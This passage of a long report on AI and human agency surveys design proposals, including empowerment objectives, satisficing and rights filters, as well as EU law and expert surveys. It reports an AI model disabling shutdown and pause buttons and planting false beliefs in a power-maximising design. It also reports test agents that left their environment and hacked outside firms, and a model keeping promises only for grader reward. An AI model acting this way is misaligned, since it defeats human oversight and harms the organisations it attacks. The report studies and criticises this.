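The broader list scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.57. A weight like this still trades agency against ratings, but designers can limit the trade by raising λ. Ratings never exceed 1 here, so with a λ of 100, no improvement in the rating could justify removing more than an extra 1 per cent of her options. If ratings had no upper limit, no finite λ would guarantee this. Designers would instead have to discard every action that removed too many options and then choose the best of the rest.

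In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a related design that penalises a recommender for the changes it causes in users' preferences. It would discourage the assistant from changing which jobs the graduate wants. But someone has to work out which changes the assistant caused and which would have happened anyway.

### Simulated learners

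Mitelut and colleagues also simulated how recommendations can reduce agency in very simple environments. They used temporal-difference learning, in which software repeatedly nudges its estimate of an action's value towards the latest result.

A slight influence can determine a person's later choices, as an invented example shows. A woman would get 10 points of enjoyment from either chess or pottery, but expects only 5 from each. Every week she picks the hobby she expects to enjoy more, then moves her estimate for it a tenth of the way towards the enjoyment she got. If an app recommends chess once and she plays it, her estimate for chess rises to 5.5, so she chooses it every week after that. After 20 weeks she expects about 9.4 points from chess and still only 5 from pottery.

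The example works only because she never tries pottery out of boredom or curiosity, or because a friend invites her. If she tried it even occasionally, she would discover that she liked it just as much. Toy models like this can show that a harmless recommendation could permanently narrow someone's choices, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens to real people. The experiment on X is more relevant because real users kept following the activists the algorithm had shown them.

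### Which options count, and who decides

Nobody can calculate all of a person's future options. Someone who faces 30 yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion possible futures, even without counting other people's choices. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems will increasingly have to make these evaluations because people can't. But then an AI system would be judging its own influence on people, or be judged by another system with similar faults. Rough estimates may be good enough for obvious cases, such as an assistant that hides every carpentry job.

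Simply counting options would also mislead. Losing ten of a supermarket's forty breakfast cereals matters much less than losing one vote. Somebody has to decide how much each option matters, which gives them power over everyone whose options they weigh. The graduate could set the weights herself, but after several months with the assistant she might give carpentry a weight of zero.

Protecting people's agency against their own wishes can be paternalistic. For example, a woman who has wanted to be a surgeon since she was twelve does not need an assistant that keeps reminding her she could be a carpenter. HumanAgencyBench raises a similar problem because it lowers a model's score for making a decision that the user asked it to make. The best reply is to penalise a system only for options it takes away, not for those a person gives up. This distinction is clear when a system hides a job advertisement,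 but much less clear when someone loses interest in a job after a hundred recommendations for something else.

Companies would also have to accept lower ratings. In the table, the broader list gets a rating of 0.7 and the narrow one gets 0.9, so a company that protected its users' agency could lose those users to a competitor. Users may not notice that they have lost agency, so the market is unlikely to correct this by itself.

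### Whether agency should ever yield to welfare

Protecting people's agency often protects their welfare too. If a pharmacy's software refuses to sell a lethal quantity of pills to a suicidal man, it removes one option now but may preserve all his later ones. The two goals conflict when the software withdraws one of five equivalent painkillers because that painkiller occasionally kills someone. Most customers lose an option and gain almost nothing, yet few people would want the painkiller back on sale. So a rule that no gain in welfare can justify removing an option is too strict.

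Under a narrower rule that is easier to defend, an AI system would almost never restrict the options that let people recover others, such as the ability to get information, change one's mind, leave or appeal. It would weigh all other options against welfare. John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free to sell himself into slavery. Designers can't be sure that their measure of well-being is right, and people who keep the protected options can object if it is wrong. This is a reply to those who would reject even the narrower rule because they think that only well-being matters.

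### Maximising human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes making people's power an AI system's whole objective. The system estimates how many different goals each person could reach. It does not try to learn what anyone wants, because people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

For each possible goal, the system estimates the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, squares that chance, and adds up the results. The person's power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of that sum. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 1² + 1² = 2, which gives one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses has four possible outcomes, and a one-half chance of reaching whichever one they try for. Their sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, which gives zero bits. Squaring therefore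 rewards the system for making people's options reliable.

The estimates allow for human error, which discourages the system from overwhelming people with options. If someone picks the right option from two about 88 per cent of the time, and makes more mistakes as the list grows, the formula's best menu for her has about six options. Giving her 20 would reduce her power, even though she could in theory reach more goals.

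The system also has a reason to check instructions because people make mistakes. In one model, a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time. If the system obeys immediately, the person's chance of getting what they want, less a small deduction for delay, is 89 per cent. Asking for confirmation once raises this figure to 96 per cent, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the extra delay.

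Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a tiny simulated grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. This shows that a system can be useful without knowing anyone's goal, but the test involved only one person and one door, which is far simpler than a city.

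To combine several people's power, the system adds up 2^(−power) for everyone and tries to keep the total low. Two people with one bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1. If the system takes away one person's last choice, her power falls to zero and she alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other person can make up for it. But with three people, the total starts at 1.5. The system could then take away one person's last choice, give the other two eight options each, and reduce the total to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25.

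*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) shows how to strengthen this protection. If designers multiply the power in the exponent by a number ξ, no gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who start with one bit each can outweigh a person's last choice. Protecting one person against a million others requires a ξ of about 20. That threshold is very high, but a Kantian would still object to letting gains to any number of people outweigh one person's last choice.

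The most serious weakness concerns human oversight. In the model, the system usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It generally leaves a pause button working, but may disable that too if it expects people to press it often or considers its own help very valuable. It might also give people false beliefs about each other to help them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham answer that such behaviour occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it, so it may not be undesirable. But this assumes that the measure is right, and people would need these buttons most if it were wrong. They do call for independent attempts to break the design, and they limit how hard the system maximises because the measure probably misses something.

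The measure also treats all goals alike, so being able to visit a dying parent counts no more than being able to visit the garden shed. Someone who could do nothing without the system can also score highly. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people, which would give it a reason to help people manage without it.

### Good enough instead of best

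In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) recommend replacing optimisation with "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They draw on post-growth economics, which rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries, and argue that AI developed in an economy that aims for endless growth is likely to pursue growth too. They would prefer an economy that aims to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. They also favour tools that increase people's autonomy, rather than agents that act by themselves.

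Satisficing can prevent the kind of loss in the speed-and-care example. A team told to reach a speed of 5 and then stop would end up at (5, 5), the best point. But a target of 8 would leave it at (8, 2), no better off than at the start, and an instruction to reach "at least 5" would allow even (10, 0). Somebody still has to choose a sensible target and a sensible way to pick among the acceptable options.

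In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way for AI systems to choose plans, called quantilization. The system starts from plans that people might ordinarily follow, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. A disaster is then at most 1/q times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and the system picks from the best 1 per cent, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. A maximiser would always choose the disastrous plan if it had the highest score.

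The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary behaviour, so a feed that started from what social media companies already do would begin with a poor set of plans. Satisficing also does not measure agency. It reduces the pressure on whatever the score omits, which could help the graduate keep her interest in carpentry, but only by luck. Competition is again a problem, because a company that settles for enough viewing time may lose users to one that wants more. O'Neill and colleagues would change the economic system that creates this competitive pressure, which is consistent but considerably harder than changing the software.

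### Rights as limits on a system's plans

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes limits that apply however highly a plan scores. Negative rights protect people from interference, such as being killed or having their property taken, while positive rights entitle them to something, such as an education. An AI system would predict which of its plans might violate negative rights and discard them. It could then pursue its ordinary goal with the remaining plans. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's measure, this does not allow benefits to a million people to make up for violating one person's rights.

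The AI system would need examples to learn from. Bajgar and Horenovsky would define a violation as whatever a designated, court-like system of adjudication would judge to be one. Adjudicators would decide only a small minority of cases, and developers would train models to predict their rulings in the rest. Engineers would then have a fairly well-defined machine-learning task and would not have to list every harmful act in advance.

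The main weakness is that an optimiser can find the filter's mistakes. Suppose 10,000 plans would violate someone's rights and also score higher than any harmless plan. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of them leaves ten, and a maximiser will choose one of those. Designers also have to decide how much risk to allow, because almost every action has a tiny chance of hurting somebody, and a self-driving car with no tolerance for risk could never drive.

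Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that they offer a framing of the problem without a concrete technical solution, and that they assume future systems will be good at predicting the effects of their actions. They also intend the limits to be only one part of a safe design. The limits would probably protect safety more than agency, because a court is unlikely to find that the assistant violated the graduate's rights by recommending accountancy too often.

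### Tools for pushing back from outside

All of these designs require a developer to adopt them. Kulynych and colleagues instead propose protective optimisation technologies, which the people affected by a system can use from outside it. Leonia's speed bumps are one example. Kulynych and colleagues also work through a credit-scoring case, in which a lender's model is trained on records of who repaid their loans. A group of borrowers could deliberately take out and repay loans to correct how the model scores people like them. If such tools cannot remove a harm, they may still move it away from the people affected or expose what the company is doing.

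People who use these tools exercise agency directly, and nobody has to calculate their options for them. But they have to pay for the tools, organise themselves and understand the system well enough to influence it. People with the fewest options are often the least able to do this. The company may treat their data as manipulation and filter it out, and fraudsters can use the same methods. Moving a harm away from one street may send it to another. The tools are most useful when a harm is visible and local, as in Leonia. The graduate would have no reason to use them, because she doesn't know that anything has happened.

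### Whether an optimiser can follow a norm

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that no amount of training can make an optimising system respect a norm. On this view, following a norm requires treating some boundaries as impossible to trade away, and stopping when one is threatened. Training with a reward signal instead converts every value into a single number and favours whatever scores highest. In one example, accuracy is worth 100 points and user satisfaction 10. If a false answer could earn 101 points for satisfaction, the system would give up accuracy.

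The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on satisfaction having no limit. If satisfaction can add at most 10 points and a true answer scores 100, the system never gives up truth for satisfaction. Sarma objects that ranking one value above another still involves a threshold at which the system stops pursuing the first and turns to the second. This is a bigger problem for a value that comes in degrees, such as thoroughness, than for a condition that an action either meets or fails. Developers can also include stopping among the actions that the system scores, so a maximiser can choose to stop.

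Sarma would answer that such a system stops because stopping scores higher, not because continuing would be wrong. That difference may be real, but it concerns why the system stops and does not show that its behaviour must be unreliable.

A bigger difficulty is that people can follow norms even though evolution selected them for reproductive success. Sarma explains that evolution produced minds with their own internal workings, which do not calculate reproductive success before every decision. The same could be true of a language model. Developers use the reward signal to adjust the model during training, but the finished model normally writes its answers without calculating a reward. Only evidence about particular models can settle whether they have learned something that works like a firm boundary.

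The evidence so far is mixed. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about the grader's preferences. That looks very much like a limit the model would give up for enough reward. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, even when cheating was the only way to pass. Stronger pressure might have changed that, but many people would also give in under enough pressure.

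There is also a tension within the theory. According to Sarma, the alarm that stops a system must work without reasoning, as pain makes someone pull a hand from a hot stove, because a faulty system can't be trusted to reason about its own faults. Yet in the same theory, norms depend too much on context for any list of rules to capture them. Heat is easy to detect without reasoning, but it is much harder to see how a reflex could detect that a medical claim lacks sufficient evidence.

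The argument is more persuasive as a warning against relying on a single score. Sarma holds that an external filter manages an optimiser without making the optimiser itself follow norms. But whether a separate component that can halt an optimiser would count as following a norm remains an open question about particular designs. If an agent is about to damage a website, it matters little to the site's owner whether the agent understands why it should stop, as long as something reliably stops it.

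## The EU AI Act and proposals based on human rights

Laws can impose limits on AI systems that developers might not choose themselves. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most extensive attempt so far. It bans a few practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides on benefits, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Several of its provisions protect safety, agency or dignity, but many of these do not apply yet, and hardly any restrict what a system may optimise.

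### What the Act requires

| Provision | What it mainly protects | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Agency | Since February 2025 |
| Ban on exploiting vulnerable people | Safety and agency | Since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Safety | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes | Dignity | Since 2 December 2026 |
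| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Safety and agency | From December 2027 |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | All three | From December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation | Dignity | In practice, probably from December 2027 |

The Act's rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, apply from August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Most of the Act's provisions protect more than one of safety, agency and dignity, and the Act does not sort them by these categories.

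The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A system that uses them breaks the ban if it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion of people's decisions need not be intended. The ban would still be hard to apply to the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI did not set out to manipulate anyone and much of the harm from flattery is probably too small to count as significant.

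The ban on exploiting vulnerability protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them easier to influence, and it can apply even when no manipulative technique is used. A companion chatbot that pressed a lonely thirteen-year-old to keep talking all night might violate the ban if the child suffered significant harm.

The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation has to choose people with the competence, training and authority to do this. Requiring authority could help prevent symbolic reviews like those Uber's drivers received. Under the Act, overseers should also stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine, which experiments suggest is difficult.

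Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who the system could harm, in what way, and how people can complain. The Dutch benefits office would have had to consider honest families whose payments it delayed. An ordinary warehouse company would not have to do this, even though the AI Act classes software that monitors and ranks workers as high-risk.

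People can also ask for a clear explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. These probably include withholding a family's benefit, but perhaps not choosing the family for a check.

Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them. Developers of the most capable ones must also look for "systemic" risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice names four such risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These rules are mostly about safety, but the risk of harmful manipulation also concerns human agency.

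### The postponement and the first investigations

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament voted in June to postpone them, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) officially attributes the postponement to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow and in setting up the national bodies that were supposed to check compliance. According to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council, which represents the member states, also presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive.

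When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan "without their knowledge or consent" (Euronews, 2025). Existing data protection law gives people some protection in the meantime, and the Amsterdam court used it to give Uber drivers an explanation. But those drivers had to go to court, whereas the AI Act would make organisations check for problems in advance.

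The same regulation weakened another duty that human oversight depends on. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The regulation also narrowed what counts as a "safety function", which helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, so software intended solely for "performance optimisation" does not qualify. This spares harmless efficiency tools from extra paperwork, but systems meant only to raise output have also injured people. Such software could still be high-risk for another reason, such as managing workers.

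In other respects the regulation improves protection. More organisations may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This could help engineers address a problem like Amsterdam's, where leaving out nationality did not remove the bias.

Enforcement has barely begun. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other organisations during tests, as the first test of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. It could open formal investigations in December and eventually fine each company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The agents had broken into four firms, including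 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's research exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The companies could argue that they meant to test only inside a closed environment, but the firms their agents hacked could reply that the agents left it.

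### Rules on uses and rules on scores

The European Commission describes the Act as a set of risk-based rules on "specific uses of AI". Regulators therefore ask where an organisation uses a system and what might go wrong, but seldom what measure the system is optimised to increase. Suppose one employer ranks applicants by how long they are likely to stay, and another by how little pay they are likely to accept. The Act classes both systems as high-risk and gives both employers the same duties, although the second ranking is worse for applicants.

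The Act's annexes come closest to regulating the measured value. Developers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models must record what the system is "designed to optimise for", and authorities can ask to see the record. If this duty had applied in April 2025, a regulator could have asked OpenAI about its reward signal based on users' ratings. But developers do not have to publish the record or choose a better measured value.

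This restraint is reasonable because officials usually know less than a company about which measures are workable, and because a company can replace a prohibited signal with another that tracks it closely. If a law banned the use of viewing time, for example, a platform could count videos watched instead. The Commission's case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act shows that regulators can still object to particular signals. A more modest change to the AI Act would require organisations to state the measured value, and the harms it leaves out, in their assessment of fundamental rights. The Dutch office would then have had to report both the money it recovered and the losses of families who had done nothing wrong.

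### Sexualised deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. The EU banned AI systems that make them after a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe. The EU regulation describes such material as sexual violence and abuse, particularly against women, and lists "human dignity" and "personal autonomy" as separate things that the material endangers.

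The separate mention of dignity is justified. A man might make such an image of a colleague, look at it and delete it without her ever finding out. She would suffer no distress and lose no options, so neither safety nor agency fully explains what is wrong. Most people would still say that he wronged her by using her body as material. Someone who shares Ruth Macklin's view that dignity is only autonomy could answer that he took away her control over her own image, but this stretches autonomy to cover a choice she never knew was at stake.

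A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system meant for this purpose, or one that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such images and that lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. An organisation also breaks the ban if it uses any AI system to make them. The Act does not generally cover people who use AI privately, so other laws would apply to a schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

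An image generator scored only on how well it follows requests would score well for making these pictures. The ban applies regardless of that score, which makes it one of the clearest examples in the Act of treating dignity as a limit. In practice the limit is not absolute, because a provider's safeguards only have to make such images sufficiently unlikely. The ban also does not cover cartoons or images of unidentifiable people.

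### Human-rights proposals in autumn 2026

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate the rest according to risk, with strong penalties. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners. The committee's evidence, from more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, is useful for identifying the kinds of harm that occur but not for estimating how common they are.

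The committee also objects that large AI developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Suppose faulty scheduling software costs each of 1,000 care homes £5,000 in claims from workers, and the developer could fix it for £1 million. The fix would prevent £5 million in claims. But if the developer's contracts make the care homes pay those claims, the developer saves £1 million by doing nothing. The care homes can't repair the software themselves. They might eventually switch to a better product, if they can tell which one is better. The committee would give responsibility to whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

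On 6 October the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI. The law professor Yuval Shany summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The resolution's preamble says that "human dignity and human agency should remain central" to how people design, use and govern AI. The resolution also calls for meaningful human oversight, effective remedies, and assessments by governments and businesses to check for harm to human rights. Thirteen states sponsored the text, and the Council adopted it without a vote. The resolution is not binding, which probably made wide agreement easier. Shany welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways.

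The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers published a joint statement on 16 November. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they want to keep the rules strong, match the pace of development to the danger, build independent capacity to test models, and create a system for safety and continuous learning. They also want extra safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. These criteria would be a better test of danger to agency than a list of industries, because people lose less when they can reverse a decision.

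DG Humana, a non-profit organisation, asks whose agency the advisers mean. It imagines a clerk in a housing office who has 40 minutes to check a software ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each. She may move any name, but she cannot see what the software ignored, and the applicants cannot speak to her. A law could protect the clerk's power to overrule the software while doing almost nothing for the applicants.

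The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to protect human dignity and individual autonomy whenever public authorities use AI, and to provide remedies for violations of human rights. States have more freedom to decide how to deal with private companies, which build most of the systems this report discusses. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it largely exempts national security.

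Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. In his view, people already know many of the right principles and now need institutions to apply them.

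Secular critics share his concern about responsibility. Domino and Weedon argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that people too often describe risk as a property of AI models, which favours technical fixes over rights, accountability and remedies. News reports on the attack on Hugging Face described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI", but human decisions about the test's design had contributed. An OpenAI team had also noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. The criticism is fair, but technical fixes also matter because a right to compensation does not close a gap in a test environment.

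### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries to find out which risks deserve most attention. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

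The experts considered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they take practical and affordable ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

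| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical measures, five still had more than a 10 per cent chance, and none fell below 5 per cent.

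These percentages are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. Experts who answer surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than good general forecasters do. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were. Their ranking of risks and their belief that affordable measures would help are probably more reliable than any single percentage.

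Loss of human agency was not among the five most severe risks. The experts gave it a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if practical measures were taken. But the scale covered ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and violations of civil rights, and did not include loss of agency itself. An expert who expected millions of people to stop making their own decisions, without losing money or legal rights, would have had trouble recording that.

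Overreliance on AI, a related risk, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not have captured everything that worried the experts, or that people may be more easily alarmed by risks outside their own field.

The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. They considered AI users and affected members of the public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave affected people only minimal to moderate responsibility. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI. Similarly, airline passengers die in crashes that engineers are responsible for preventing. But airlines and manufacturers face binding standards, inspections and lawsuits,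 while comparable pressure on AI developers is new or missing.

### How often laws and companies mention lost agency

The US federal government has paid little attention to this risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studied 684 federal documents about AI, including adopted and proposed laws, from January 2020 to January 2026. Of these, 332 mentioned the security of AI systems and 64 mentioned loss of human agency. Only 16 of the 64 described detailed measures against it. No document described detailed measures against the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

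An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. The collection mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, so existing consumer or employment law may protect agency in ways that the count does not include. Hung and colleagues found that the gaps tended to involve harms that are complex, indirect or cumulative, or for which nobody is clearly responsible, and loss of agency often has all of these features.

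Companies mention it even less. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900.

| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |

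Only four of the 200 companies acknowledged loss of agency, all of them among the 100 largest. The share among the 1,000 largest companies could be as high as about 3 per cent. The sample leaves out several leading AI developers that are not listed on a stock exchange. A company can also manage a risk without reporting it, and reporting a risk does not mean the company is doing anything about it. But outsiders cannot check how a company handles a risk it does not report, and the AI Act does not require companies to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create.

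### Objections to relying on rights

Rights such as dignity and autonomy are vague. A developer told to respect them may not know what to change, and a company with good lawyers can argue that almost any product complies. Compliance with precise rules is easier to check. A ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes, for example, is much clearer to a developer than the Framework Convention's duty to respect individual autonomy.

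However, judges have long turned vague rights into usable rules. The Dutch court that struck down the fraud-detection system SyRI relied on the right to respect for private life, which does not mention algorithms. Precise rules can also be easier to evade. Amazon, for example, argued that its ranking of workers was not a quota. Precise rules against known abuses work best alongside broad rights, which can cover abuses that nobody foresaw. But broad rights need a court or regulator with the power to interpret them, and the UN resolution does not create one.

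Another objection is that regulation delays useful systems. In the Swedish breast screening trial, doctors with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If the cost of compliance delayed such software for a year in a country that screens a million women annually, doctors would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening. Nobody would know which women the delay had harmed, so those women could not complain about it.

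This argument is strong against duplicate paperwork but weaker against checking systems whose benefits nobody has shown. The 2026 regulation already lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law gives equal protection. A fundamental rights assessment of the Dutch risk model would have cost very little compared with the harm the model caused. Postponing the rules also harms people who are hard to identify, such as an applicant who never learns why software rejected him.

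Rights are least suited to dealing with harms spread across many people, because a right belongs to a particular person, who usually has to show that somebody violated it. On X, for example, the ranked feed shifted users' political opinions slightly on average, but no single user could prove that the algorithm had changed theirs.

Some duties avoid this problem because they do not depend on finding a victim. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess risks to society as a whole, and the AI Act requires something similar from developers of the most capable models. Public reporting might also help. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent compared with similar European firms. But emissions can be measured in tonnes, while there is no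 agreed unit for lost agency, and companies left to choose their own would probably choose one that made their results look better.
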